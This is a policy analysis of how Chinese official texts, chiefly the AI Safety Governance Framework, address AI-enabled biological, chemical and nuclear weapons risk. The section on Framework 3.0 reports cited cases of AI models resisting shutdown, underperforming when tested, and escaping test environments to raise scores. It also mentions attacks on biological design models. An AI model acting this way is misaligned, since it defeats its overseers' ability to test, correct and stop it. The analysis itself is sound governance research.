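# How Chinese official texts on AI and biosecurity treat weapons of mass destruction

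## The documents, who issues them and how to read them

Chinese government bodies have addressed the misuse of AI and of biology for weapons of mass destruction in two sets of documents that developed separately. The biological and arms-control documents are mostly older and include a Biosecurity Law, export rules, papers that Chinese diplomats submit to treaty meetings, and a code of conduct for scientists. The AI documents date mainly from 2023 onward. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a yearly publication in which a national standards committee lists the risks it sees in AI, including weapons. Some of these texts are law, many are advice, and a few are statements of foreign policy with no legal force inside China.

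Chinese AI texts tend to use the term 核生化导武器, "nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons", where English-language writing usually uses CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The Chinese term includes missiles and leaves out radiological devices. The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a document with "AI safety" in its official English title may cover deliberate attacks as much as malfunctions.

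### AI uplift

The danger in the AI texts is uplift, the extra ability a person or group gains from AI beyond what other available sources would give them. The comparison matters because much of the relevant information is already in libraries and online. Researchers try to measure the difference with uplift studies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these compare how well people perform a task with an AI system against a baseline such as internet access alone. Studies of real weapons work could breach national security law or the weapons treaties, so researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

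Results have shifted as the models have improved. Early studies found little or no effect, though their samples were small. A later study found that AI systems without safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory study in which AI had not improved novices' performance, and found that the models had often given wrong advice (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 were more accurate, which is a reason to doubt that the 2025 result still holds.

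Governments have taken the possibility seriously without waiting for a firm estimate. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that risk-assessment teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

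Regulators have trouble here because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. "Dual-use" describes knowledge, materials, equipment or software that serves both peaceful and weapons purposes. For example, according to *Converging Risks* (2026), a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an AI system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments.

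### From national law to voluntary code

National laws rank highest among the texts discussed here. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and they bind companies, individuals and government offices. A law can still be very general. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, it added an Article 20 on AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the article says that the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight. These are tasks for the government, and the article gives AI companies no specific duties.

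Regulations rank below laws and contain more of the detail. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the senior ones, and ministries and agencies issue rules beneath them. The 2023 measures on generative AI are agency rules, and they bind the companies they cover. The journalist Teng (2023) reported that the final version covers only generative AI programmes available to the public and excludes research and development. The measures therefore do not apply to a laboratory that trains a capable model and keeps it in-house, even though the model may already have learned whatever dangerous knowledge its training data contained.

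Chinese national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix "GB", or recommended, with the prefix "GB/T". GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory, so companies must follow it. GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services, is recommended, so companies must follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China publish both kinds.

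A guidance framework has less force than a standard. The most important example here is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024. It released the second edition on 15 September 2025, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* records, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. TC260 also publishes practice guides, which the law firm Morrison Foerster likewise classes as practical guidance rather than binding regulation.

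The Framework matters even though it is weak as law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also non-regulatory, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said of the third edition that it is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick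 for companies, in an interview in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) on the Chinese-language site 华侨网.

We can learn only a limited amount about weapons from this record. The standards that went quickly from plan to practice concern content labels, and Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. It is unclear whether a clause on biological weapons would move as quickly.

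The State Council Information Office issues white papers, which set out government policy for readers at home and abroad but create no duties. The relevant one is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, from November 2025. Diplomatic initiatives are proposals to other governments and are also non-binding. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* recounts that President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Third Belt and Road Forum. Such proposals can still lead to domestic work. TC260 described Framework 1.0 as a way of implementing the initiative, and the announcement of the third edition, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), also connects that edition to the initiative.

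Voluntary scientific codes have an effect only if people adopt them. Of the Chinese codes, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles that Chinese and foreign scientists published in 2021, have the widest international following.

### The issuing bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI, and Sheehan and Singer describe it as the country's most powerful regulator in those fields. It writes binding rules and can act against companies that break them. TC260 drafts technical standards under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre for Framework 3.0, along with research institutes and companies. The acknowledgements in Framework 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei. The framework thus has a regulator's backing and draws on industry expertise,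 but neither the CAC nor TC260 works mainly on weapons control.

The two bodies' relationship also helps explain why so much of the AI material is guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and maintains its influence through TC260's annual updates.

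The Department of Arms Control in the Foreign Ministry has a different job. Its diplomats represent China in negotiations on disarmament and non-proliferation and prepare the country's positions for treaty meetings. They do not license or inspect AI companies. Their papers refer repeatedly to four international instruments:

- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, and has no body to verify that members comply.
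- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, China among them, forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and commits all of them to negotiate on disarmament.
- UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery away from non-state actors.

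All four predate modern AI, and none mentions it.

### Terrorism and proliferation

A government can frame the danger of weapons of mass destruction as terrorism or as proliferation. In the terrorism framing, the danger is that terrorists, extremists or criminals get hold of weapons, and the response is policing, limits on access and joint action against such groups. In the proliferation framing, the danger is that weapons capability spreads to any new holder, including states, and the response is treaties, export controls and verification.

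The actors a text names, the remedies it proposes and the institutions it puts in charge help to show whether it frames the threat as terrorism or proliferation. Mentions of "terrorists" and "extremists" suggest a terrorism framing, as do chatbot filters, police cooperation and a leading role for police, security services or internet regulators. Mentions of "states" or "any recipient" suggest a proliferation framing, as do export licences, inspections and a leading role for the arms-control department, the Ministry of Commerce (which licenses exports) or treaty organisations.

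The signs sometimes conflict. Resolution 1540 is about non-state actors, yet much of what it requires is export and border control. In the English text printed by China Daily, the weapons clause of Framework 2.0 mentions extremists and terrorists, but also harm to "existing control regimes". In such cases, the remedy and the institution are usually better evidence than the actor, because a government can easily mention terrorists in almost any security document.

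The choice of framing also has practical effects outside China. An essay in TIME criticises AI companies for concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and paying too little attention to states and organised groups. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Real cases like this can be hard to classify, because a trained scientist might work for a government, for a group or alone. A rule aimed at terrorists would cover only some of these possibilities.

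### Five questions about a provision

Official texts in any country can sound firm while requiring little. Five questions make it easier to compare them.

1. Does the provision name the weapon, or only "major risks" or "national security"?
2. Does it name the AI capability, such as designing a pathogen or guiding a novice through laboratory work?
3. Does it name the actor who might misuse that capability?
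4. Does it impose a duty on someone identifiable, such as a developer, a laboratory or an exporter?
5. Does it set a measurable threshold or a penalty?

Resolution 1540 names the weapons and the actors and imposes a clear duty on states. It does not mention AI, and it leaves penalties to national law. Among the Chinese AI texts, TC260's Framework 1.0 names the weapons and the "non-experts" who might build them but carries no penalty, while the 2023 generative AI measures impose duties on companies but do not mention CBRN weapons.

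The fifth question is the hardest to satisfy, both in China and elsewhere. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's safety policy has such thresholds for CBRN weapons, but when the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not establish whether the model had reached the relevant one and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as a research topic. The lack of a numerical threshold in a Chinese text is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than the lack of any duty.

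### Main texts, 2016 to 2026

| Date | Text | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Proposal for a model code of conduct for biological scientists | China and Pakistan, at a BWC review conference | Diplomatic proposal |
| October 2020 | Biosecurity Law (in force April 2021) | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | National law |
| October 2020 | Export Control Law (in force December 2020) | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | National law |
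| July 2021 | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Chinese and foreign scientists | Voluntary code |
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI services (in force August 2023) | CAC and six other bodies | Binding agency rules |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Diplomatic initiative |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance |
| October 2024 | Regulations on the export control of dual-use items (in force December 2024) | State Council | Binding regulation |
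| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260, with the national computer emergency response centre | Guidance |
| 28 October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI (in force January 2026) | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | National law |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation | State Council Information Office | Policy statement |
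| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance |

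## How the AI Safety Governance Framework describes the weapons risk

Every edition of the Framework pairs a list of risks with measures against them, and the lists in the first two editions each contain a short entry on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 rewrote that entry almost completely between September 2024 and September 2025, changing its description of who the dangerous user is, how AI helps that user, and what harm follows. Much of the new material in the third edition, from September 2026, concerns cyberattacks and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

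### Framework 1.0: non-experts and dual-use items

TC260 sorted the risks in Framework 1.0 into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased data or a model that nobody can explain. Application risks come from what people do with the technology, and the committee divided these into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The weapons passage is the last of the three real-world entries, under the heading "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies".

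The weapons entry in the AI Safety Governance Framework concerns non-experts. In the committee's own English text, AI could seriously endanger national security, economic security and public health by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use these weapons. This is very close to the idea of uplift, since the danger is that people whose lack of training used to stop them can now make an attempt. The entry does not cover people who already have the training, such as virologists or chemists, though AI might help them work faster or design something worse than any known agent.

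"Greatly" was a strong word to use in 2024, given the results of the early uplift studies, and TC260 cited no evidence for it. But the sentence describes what AI could do if people abused it, and is not a finding about the models available then. Later results support the wording better than the early studies did.

Of the four verbs, "acquire" covers buying or stealing a weapon without making one, and "use" covers the attack itself. TC260 applied all four verbs to all four kinds of weapon, though the obstacles differ widely. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which no chatbot can supply. "Synthesise" suits a toxin or a virus but makes little sense for a missile. A reader cannot tell which weapon the committee thought AI was most likely to put within reach. The drafters may have had biology in mind, since they mention public health, but that is weak evidence.

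Framework 1.0 mentions terrorism in its entry on illegal and criminal activities, alongside violence, gambling and drugs. That entry warns that AI might teach criminal techniques or help people hide their crimes. The weapons entry, which comes next, doesn't mention terrorists, so it gives no motive for someone making a weapon. It also covers cyber weapons, which AI might design to find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets.

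The heading uses "dual-use items" (两用物项), a standard term from the older field of Chinese export control that also appears in the title of the State Council's 2024 regulations. Export controls cover goods, software and technical data that pass from a supplier to a recipient, whereas the entry describes an untrained person getting help from a machine. TC260 seems to have used the closest existing term for a new problem.

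The countermeasures in the first edition also do not match its list of risks. TC260 told developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets, but its list of data risks did not yet mention weapons knowledge. The entry on improper training content covers information that is false, biased or in breach of copyright, and the "illegal, malicious, or extreme" output that may result.

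When Framework 1.0 came out, AI Safety in China credited it with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning the risks of the most advanced models. That is a fair description of the framework's breadth, since its list of risks includes weapons misuse and an AI system that replicates itself and tries to seize control from humans. Both were notable in a Chinese standards body's first document of this kind. But "substantial" is harder to defend when it comes to depth, because CBRN weapons take up about half of one of the list's 26 entries.

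### Framework 2.0: knowledge and capabilities out of control

According to SESEC, the second edition kept the overall structure of the first and refined the classification of risks. It gave the weapons risk its own heading, which refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", covers the same four kinds of weapon as before and no longer mentions dual-use items.

The Chinese word translated here as "loss of control", 失控, is broader than the English phrase, which in writing on AI safety usually means that an AI system escapes human direction. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), says that Chinese writers have no established definition of the word for AI and use its ordinary meaning. In that ordinary meaning, either a thing stops behaving according to rules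 or to people's wishes, or people lose their hold over it. The second sense fits the weapons entry better, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asks while the authorities have lost their hold over who can obtain the knowledge.

China Daily (2025) summarized the entry at some length in English and quoted parts of it. The argument starts with training data, which is often broad and varied and may include foundational knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The word "foundational" suggests textbook science more than working instructions.

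The framework then adds retrieval-augmented generation, which some AI systems use to answer questions. When a user asks something, the software searches a database or the web and passes the results to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Such a system can draw on documents that were never in the training data, so a developer who removed every weapons-related paper before training would still have to worry about what the finished system could look up.

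The framework then warns that, without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could exploit these abilities to get the relevant know-how "and even to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons. Most of the difficulty lies in the step that "and even" introduces, since someone who knows how a weapon works still needs materials, equipment, money and practical skill to get one. The passages that China Daily printed don't explain how AI would help with any of these. The evidence of uplift has also been most mixed for laboratory work.

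The last step is the failure of existing controls, which increases the risks to peace and security in every region. The Framework does not specify which "control regimes" could fail. The term could cover treaties, export controls and domestic rules on dangerous materials. These systems work best on things that inspectors can count or customs officers can stop, which excludes the knowledge in a downloaded model. This may be why the Framework describes the controls as failing, though it does not say so.

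Framework 1.0, the 2024 version, did not explain how AI would help anyone, but it described the effect as a change in the skill required. Framework 2.0 explains how AI would help and describes the risk as certain people gaining access to knowledge. It does not address whether they could have found the same knowledge in a library. The older entry is vaguer, but it is closer to the strict definition of uplift, because a change in required skill implies a comparison with working without AI.

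The change of actor also affects who is covered. A trained chemist in a terrorist group is not one of the "non-experts", and an amateur with a private grudge and no cause may not count as a terrorist. Neither term covers a government's weapons programme, which is relevant to how China frames the threat as a whole.

Smaller changes also shift the framework's focus towards international security. The 2025 version refers to harm to peace and security across all regions, whereas the 2024 version named national security, the economy and public health. The verb "acquire" now applies to know-how instead of weapons, so the text no longer covers someone who buys or steals a finished weapon. The English sentence that China Daily quoted also omits missiles, although the heading includes them. That could be a translator's slip, and it matters little.

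The entry's place in the classification hardly changed. China Daily lists it with the real-world threats, ahead of a new category of "derivative" risks that covers AI's wider effects on society. TC260 thus continued to treat weapons misuse as something people do with AI. This is slightly inconsistent with the new explanation, which starts with the training data and so with a property of the model. The distinction affects who has to act. The company that runs a chatbot can deal with much of the problem by monitoring users and blocking requests if the problem lies in use, but a problem in the model requires the developer to act before release. That may be the developer's only chance with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and modify it.

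Two passages outside the weapons entry in Framework 2.0 are also needed to understand the full risk of biological weapons. One is about open-source models, which the drafters thought would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", according to Sheehan and Singer. The other is about research ethics in biology and genetics, where AI makes biological information more widely accessible. A group that downloaded a model could remove its safeguards or train it further on specialist papers, and no company would be able to see this happen.

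### How much the second edition concedes

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, have given the best-known reading of the 2025 entry. They think the entry may be the fullest admission "by the Chinese government" that training a modern AI model "inevitably" brings in dual-use knowledge. It is at least more detailed on this point than the first edition, Framework 1.0, which had no account of how weapons knowledge gets into a model. The 2025 entry opens with one.

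"Inevitably" is stronger than anything in the published English. According to China Daily's summary, developers "often" use broad data, which "may" include weapons-related knowledge. The 2025 framework also recommends that developers exclude such data, which suggests that doing so is possible. As quoted by Sheehan and Singer, that recommendation repeats the English of Framework 1.0 almost word for word, although TC260 described the problem much more fully in 2025.

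Sheehan and Singer may well be right about the technology, because much of the science behind these weapons is also ordinary physics, chemistry and biology. A developer who tried to remove all of it would end up with a model with very little scientific knowledge. But TC260 did not make this argument about AI training in the entry.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is an official document, but attributing it to "the Chinese government" needs some care. A standards committee and its partners produced it, with the involvement of people who advise the state. The Foreign Ministry or the Party leadership may not describe the danger in the same terms.

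Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the Chinese-language explainers that accompanied the second edition. In a passage translated by Sheehan and Singer, Hong listed the treatment of extreme risks among the most important updates and said it brought existential risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour, into policy considerations. The comment shows that a well-placed Chinese scholar took the framework's treatment of extreme risks seriously. But it gives the second edition a little too much credit, since both examples were already in the first edition and only the explanation was new.

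Sheehan and Singer concluded that, on balance, TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 as a whole mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week, and a week later, at the UN General Assembly, China promoted a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. The first edition had also led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer did find some evidence that TC260 was writing for foreign readers, since both editions came with an official English translation and the drafters tied the first to the Global AI Governance Initiative. If they are right about the main audience, the weapons entry is reasonable evidence of what Chinese technical advisers think.

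The weapons risk is one of nearly thirty in Framework 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer treat the Party's ranking of them as an open question, so its inclusion is limited evidence of priorities. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, a speaker took a similar view of Chinese official thinking on AI safety in general, including misuse. The speaker thought the government had "put it on the table" but had not yet decided what to make of it. The 2025 entry is consistent with that view, since the drafters explained the danger carefully but did not address how likely or urgent it is.

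### Framework 3.0: catastrophic risks, agents and cyberattack

The third edition keeps what Xinhua's release notice calls the core logic of the earlier ones: classify the risks, respond with technology, and add wider governance. In its general principles, TC260 proposes to actively study consensus guidelines (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险), an aim with no counterpart in Framework 1.0.

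The statement of principles does not define "catastrophic", but almost any definition would cover biological or nuclear weapons and an AI system beyond human control. The stated aim uses the verb "study", which commits nobody to an outcome. Even so, it brings catastrophic risks into the document's opening statement, where Framework 1.0 had only general language about preventing risks. The principle on safety changed similarly. In 2024 TC260 promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development.

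The preface sets out more specific concerns from 2026. It describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and singles out cyberattacks that AI makes more automatic and larger in scale. Its other concerns are that dangers in cyberspace will spread into the physical world and that self-improving AI may develop in ways people can neither foresee nor control. The preface does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

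The framework's most visible new focus is AI agents. An appendix on managing their risks fills about nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. In a boxed note, TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, lowered their performance when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The note is about agents, but the behavior during tests also matters for weapons risk. If a model can hide its abilities from evaluators, a test may fail to detect its dangerous biological or chemical knowledge.

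Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who described the third edition as a yardstick for regulators, also stresses agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen says the first edition covered inherent and application risks, the second added derivative ones, and the third made a "structural shift" towards agents and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen does not mention weapons in describing any of the three editions.

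Framework 3.0 has a separate subsection on cyberattack, and its reasoning resembles that of the 2024 weapons entry, which also described AI helping non-experts. TC260 writes that AI greatly lowers the technical threshold for an attack, letting someone carry out a complex operation by giving instructions in everyday language, or even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The committee now had cases to cite, and another boxed note refers to research and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attack simulations on their own and got past the limits of the test environment. The heading for the spread of attack capability uses 扩散, an ordinary word for "spread" that also means "proliferation" in Chinese arms-control language.

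Some of the entries on inherent risks also matter for weapons, though TC260 does not make the connection there. It observes that knowledge from training data lies hidden in a model's parameters, and that a model may fail to "forget" sensitive information, which users can then extract with leading questions or an attack. TC260's concern is leaks of data or personal information, but the same mechanism would apply to knowledge about pathogens or nerve agents. This is a more technical version of the point that Sheehan and Singer found in the second edition.

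The entry on unreliable safety mechanisms is also relevant, because users of open-source models may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once. TC260 also criticizes closed models because their makers set the rules alone and outsiders have difficulty checking them. The problem with open models is worse for weapons misuse, because a dangerous open model stays in circulation, while the developer of a closed model can fix poor safeguards once somebody notices them.

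Both earlier editions included weapons among the application risks. In the Chinese text of this edition, the subsection on cyberattack begins on page 7 and the application risks continue to page 12. The preface, the principles and the entries up to the cyberattack subsection don't show whether TC260 kept, moved, shortened or expanded the weapons entry.

On 15 September 2026, the day after the release of Framework 3.0, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer, as reported by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), did not mention biological weapons. Guo said that China takes the various risks of AI very seriously and works to prevent its abuse, pointed to Framework 3.0 as an update to the classification of risks and to the measures against them,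 and called for global rules with the UN as the main channel.

Five days before the reply, *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, ran a brief headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", which suggests that officials were still interested in the subject. ("AIxBio" refers to the intersection of AI and biology.) The reply shows that the Framework has a diplomatic use, even if its main readers are in China, since a foreign-policy official used it to answer a question about AI and biological weapons.

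### The five questions

The table applies the five questions about a provision to the weapons entries in the first two editions and to the new aim on catastrophic risks in the third.

| Question | 1.0: weapons entry | 2.0: weapons entry | 3.0: aim on catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the weapon named? | Yes, all four kinds | Yes, all four kinds | No |
| Is the AI capability named? | Partly: it lowers the skill required | Partly: it supplies knowledge from training data and retrieval | No |
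| Is the actor named? | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists | No |
| Is there a duty on someone identifiable? | No | No | No |
| Is there a threshold or penalty? | No | No | No |

Both answers on capability are "partly" because neither entry identifies a task that an evaluator could test. "Reducing capability requirements" might mean that a model explains a textbook, corrects a failed experiment or plans a purchase, each of which needs a different test. The entries also don't distinguish a general chatbot from a biological design tool, which is a model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. The distinction matters because a chatbot mostly helps people who lack knowledge, while a design tool is more useful to people who already have it.

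The entries describe a danger but assign no duties. Other parts of the Framework recommend measures in response. The 2025 wording makes the danger depend on whether governance is "effective", but it is unclear in the published English who must govern or what would count as effective.

The closest thing to a threshold is in the general governance measures of Framework 1.0, where TC260 proposed that AI systems be registered once their computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold". It gave no figure and did not link the proposal to weapons. Framework 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks by three factors, which Sheehan and Singer list as the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. TC260 uses much the same three in Framework 3.0.

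These factors are better suited to grading a popular chatbot than a specialised scientific model. A biological design tool with a few dozen users would rate low on scale, and perhaps on general intelligence too, however dangerous its output. Its grade would then depend almost entirely on how a regulator judged its application, and the weapons entries of 2024 and 2025 contain very little guidance for that judgment.

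## What AI developers are told to do

The Framework gives its advice on handling AI risks in separate chapters from its list of risks. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described the second edition as a move from a static list of risks to a method covering the full life cycle. In the third edition, TC260 divides its safety guidelines among the people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. All of this is guidance, and the legal duties of AI companies come mostly from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI.

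### Training data

In the 2024 edition of the Framework, TC260 advised developers to select training data strictly and to leave out "sensitive data" from high-risk fields, among them missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second edition repeated the advice almost unchanged. It is up to developers to act on the advice, since they choose the data, but it is not binding.

TC260 did not define "sensitive data" in the first edition. Working instructions for a nerve agent would surely count, but it is much less clear whether an ordinary virology paper would. TC260 also gave no way to check compliance with this clause, such as sampling the data or testing whether the finished model had learned sensitive data anyway.

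A table at the end of Framework 1.0 matches each risk with measures against it. TC260 listed the exclusion of weapons data as a measure against improper or poisoned training data and against data leaks. For the weapons risk itself, the only measures are tracing end use and limiting services. The drafters may have thought of weapons data more as secrets a model could leak than as knowledge that could make its users more dangerous.

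Developers can also try to remove harmful knowledge from a model after training. AI Safety in China describes a 2025 method from Peking University and Tsinghua University that erases harmful information from a model's internal representations and is meant to keep retraining from restoring it. The method did better than others on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. This kind of research matters most for open-weight models, because everyone who downloads the model gets whatever knowledge the developer left in it. The countermeasures in Framework 1.0 do not include removing knowledge after training.

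### Refusals and filters

Developers can make a chatbot decline to help with a weapon by training it to refuse or by adding a filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers. Framework 1.0 does not specifically ask for either in the case of weapons. Its closest advice is to limit a service according to what its users need it for, and to "cut AI systems' features that might be abused". This works for a bank's customer-service bot but is much harder to apply to a general assistant, because the features that would help someone grow a dangerous bacterium also help biology students.

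The binding rule, in the 2023 interim measures, is broader and does not mention weapons. A company that offers generative AI to the public in China must stop and remove any unlawful output it discovers, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is breaking the law through the service, it must restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report that too. Instructions for a biological weapon would very probably count as unlawful output. But these duties apply only once the company discovers a problem, and a company that never tests its chatbot on dangerous biology may not discover one.

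Testing for weapons knowledge appears to be weak in China. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails. He was referring to guardrails in general, but testing for weapons knowledge is unlikely to be more advanced than other safety testing, because it requires specialists and secure handling of the results.

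Refusals are also a poor fit for biological design tools, whose users may enter a protein sequence rather than a plain-language question. Researchers from Peking University and four other universities tested the safety of such models with 429 known toxin and viral proteins. Their attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Chatbot companies' text filters would not have caught much of this, and the Framework's early advice on filtering and limiting services was clearly written for conversational products.

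### Tracing, monitoring and emergencies

Only one measure in Framework 1.0 mentions weapons of mass destruction by that name. In it, TC260 advised improving "the ability to trace the end use of AI systems" to prevent their use in making such weapons. "End use" is another term from export control, where a seller asks what a buyer intends to do with a machine or a chemical. For a chatbot, tracing would presumably mean keeping logs and looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations. TC260 did not explain what tracing would involve, how long a company should keep the logs, or who could read them.

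The same edition also advises companies that run AI services to monitor risks in real time, reserve the right in their contracts to cut off users who misuse the system, and promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. TC260 also proposed a wider emergency mechanism, with plans and drills, that would need both the government and companies to take part. The Framework makes none of this binding, but the interim measures require AI services offered to the public to do some of the reporting and cut off some users.

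TC260 followed up with a practice guide on emergencies on 22 September 2025. It covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, data security failures such as leaks, and cyberattacks on AI systems. It sets out four levels of severity and steps for preparation, monitoring, response and review. AI Safety in China found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide but none to other dangerous misuse. The guide therefore does not address weapons directly, though a company could still treat weapons instructions as illegal content and follow the same steps.

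The severity scale would work badly for a case in which an AI service helps one user with a pathogen. Companies assess the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. In this case the service would keep running, the company would lose nothing, and there might be no visible harm until an attack. A company that counted only actual harm would give the incident a low rating when a quick response could do the most good.

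The new AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law does not address weapons misuse. AI Safety in China observes that the article addresses no specific AI risk, not even the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which would be the obvious one for this law to cover.

### Releasing open-weight models

Tracing, monitoring and limits on services all depend on a company controlling access to the model. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model on their own computers, so no company has that control. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard, in China or elsewhere, for deciding when to release such a model.

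Chinese official texts also promote openness. TC260's Framework 1.0 recommends making AI technologies available "under open-source terms" in a passage on supply-chain security. The committee had just warned that foreign export restrictions could cut off chips, software and tools. Shared technology makes China less dependent on any one supplier, so on this view open release improves security, which helps explain why officials have been slow to restrict it.

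In the second edition, TC260 recognised that criminals might misuse open models but offered a single countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The third edition appears to go further. An interviewer for state television said it defines prohibited acts and draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models, according to 华侨网. These prohibitions apply to people who download a model. They may influence companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators, but they will do little to stop someone planning an attack.

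China's binding rules mostly do not cover the release of models. In an article in *Science*, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote that regulation focuses on providers of AI services and exempts both research and the open-sourcing of models. The group included the lead drafters of two expert proposals for an AI law, as well as employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who have a commercial interest in open release. According to AI Safety in China, the group saw possible "extreme risks" in the misuse of open models and recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones.

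Officials have so far allowed developers to release strong models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable, but regulators may not have tested these models for biological uplift, in which case the lack of intervention would be little evidence of how officials judged that particular risk.

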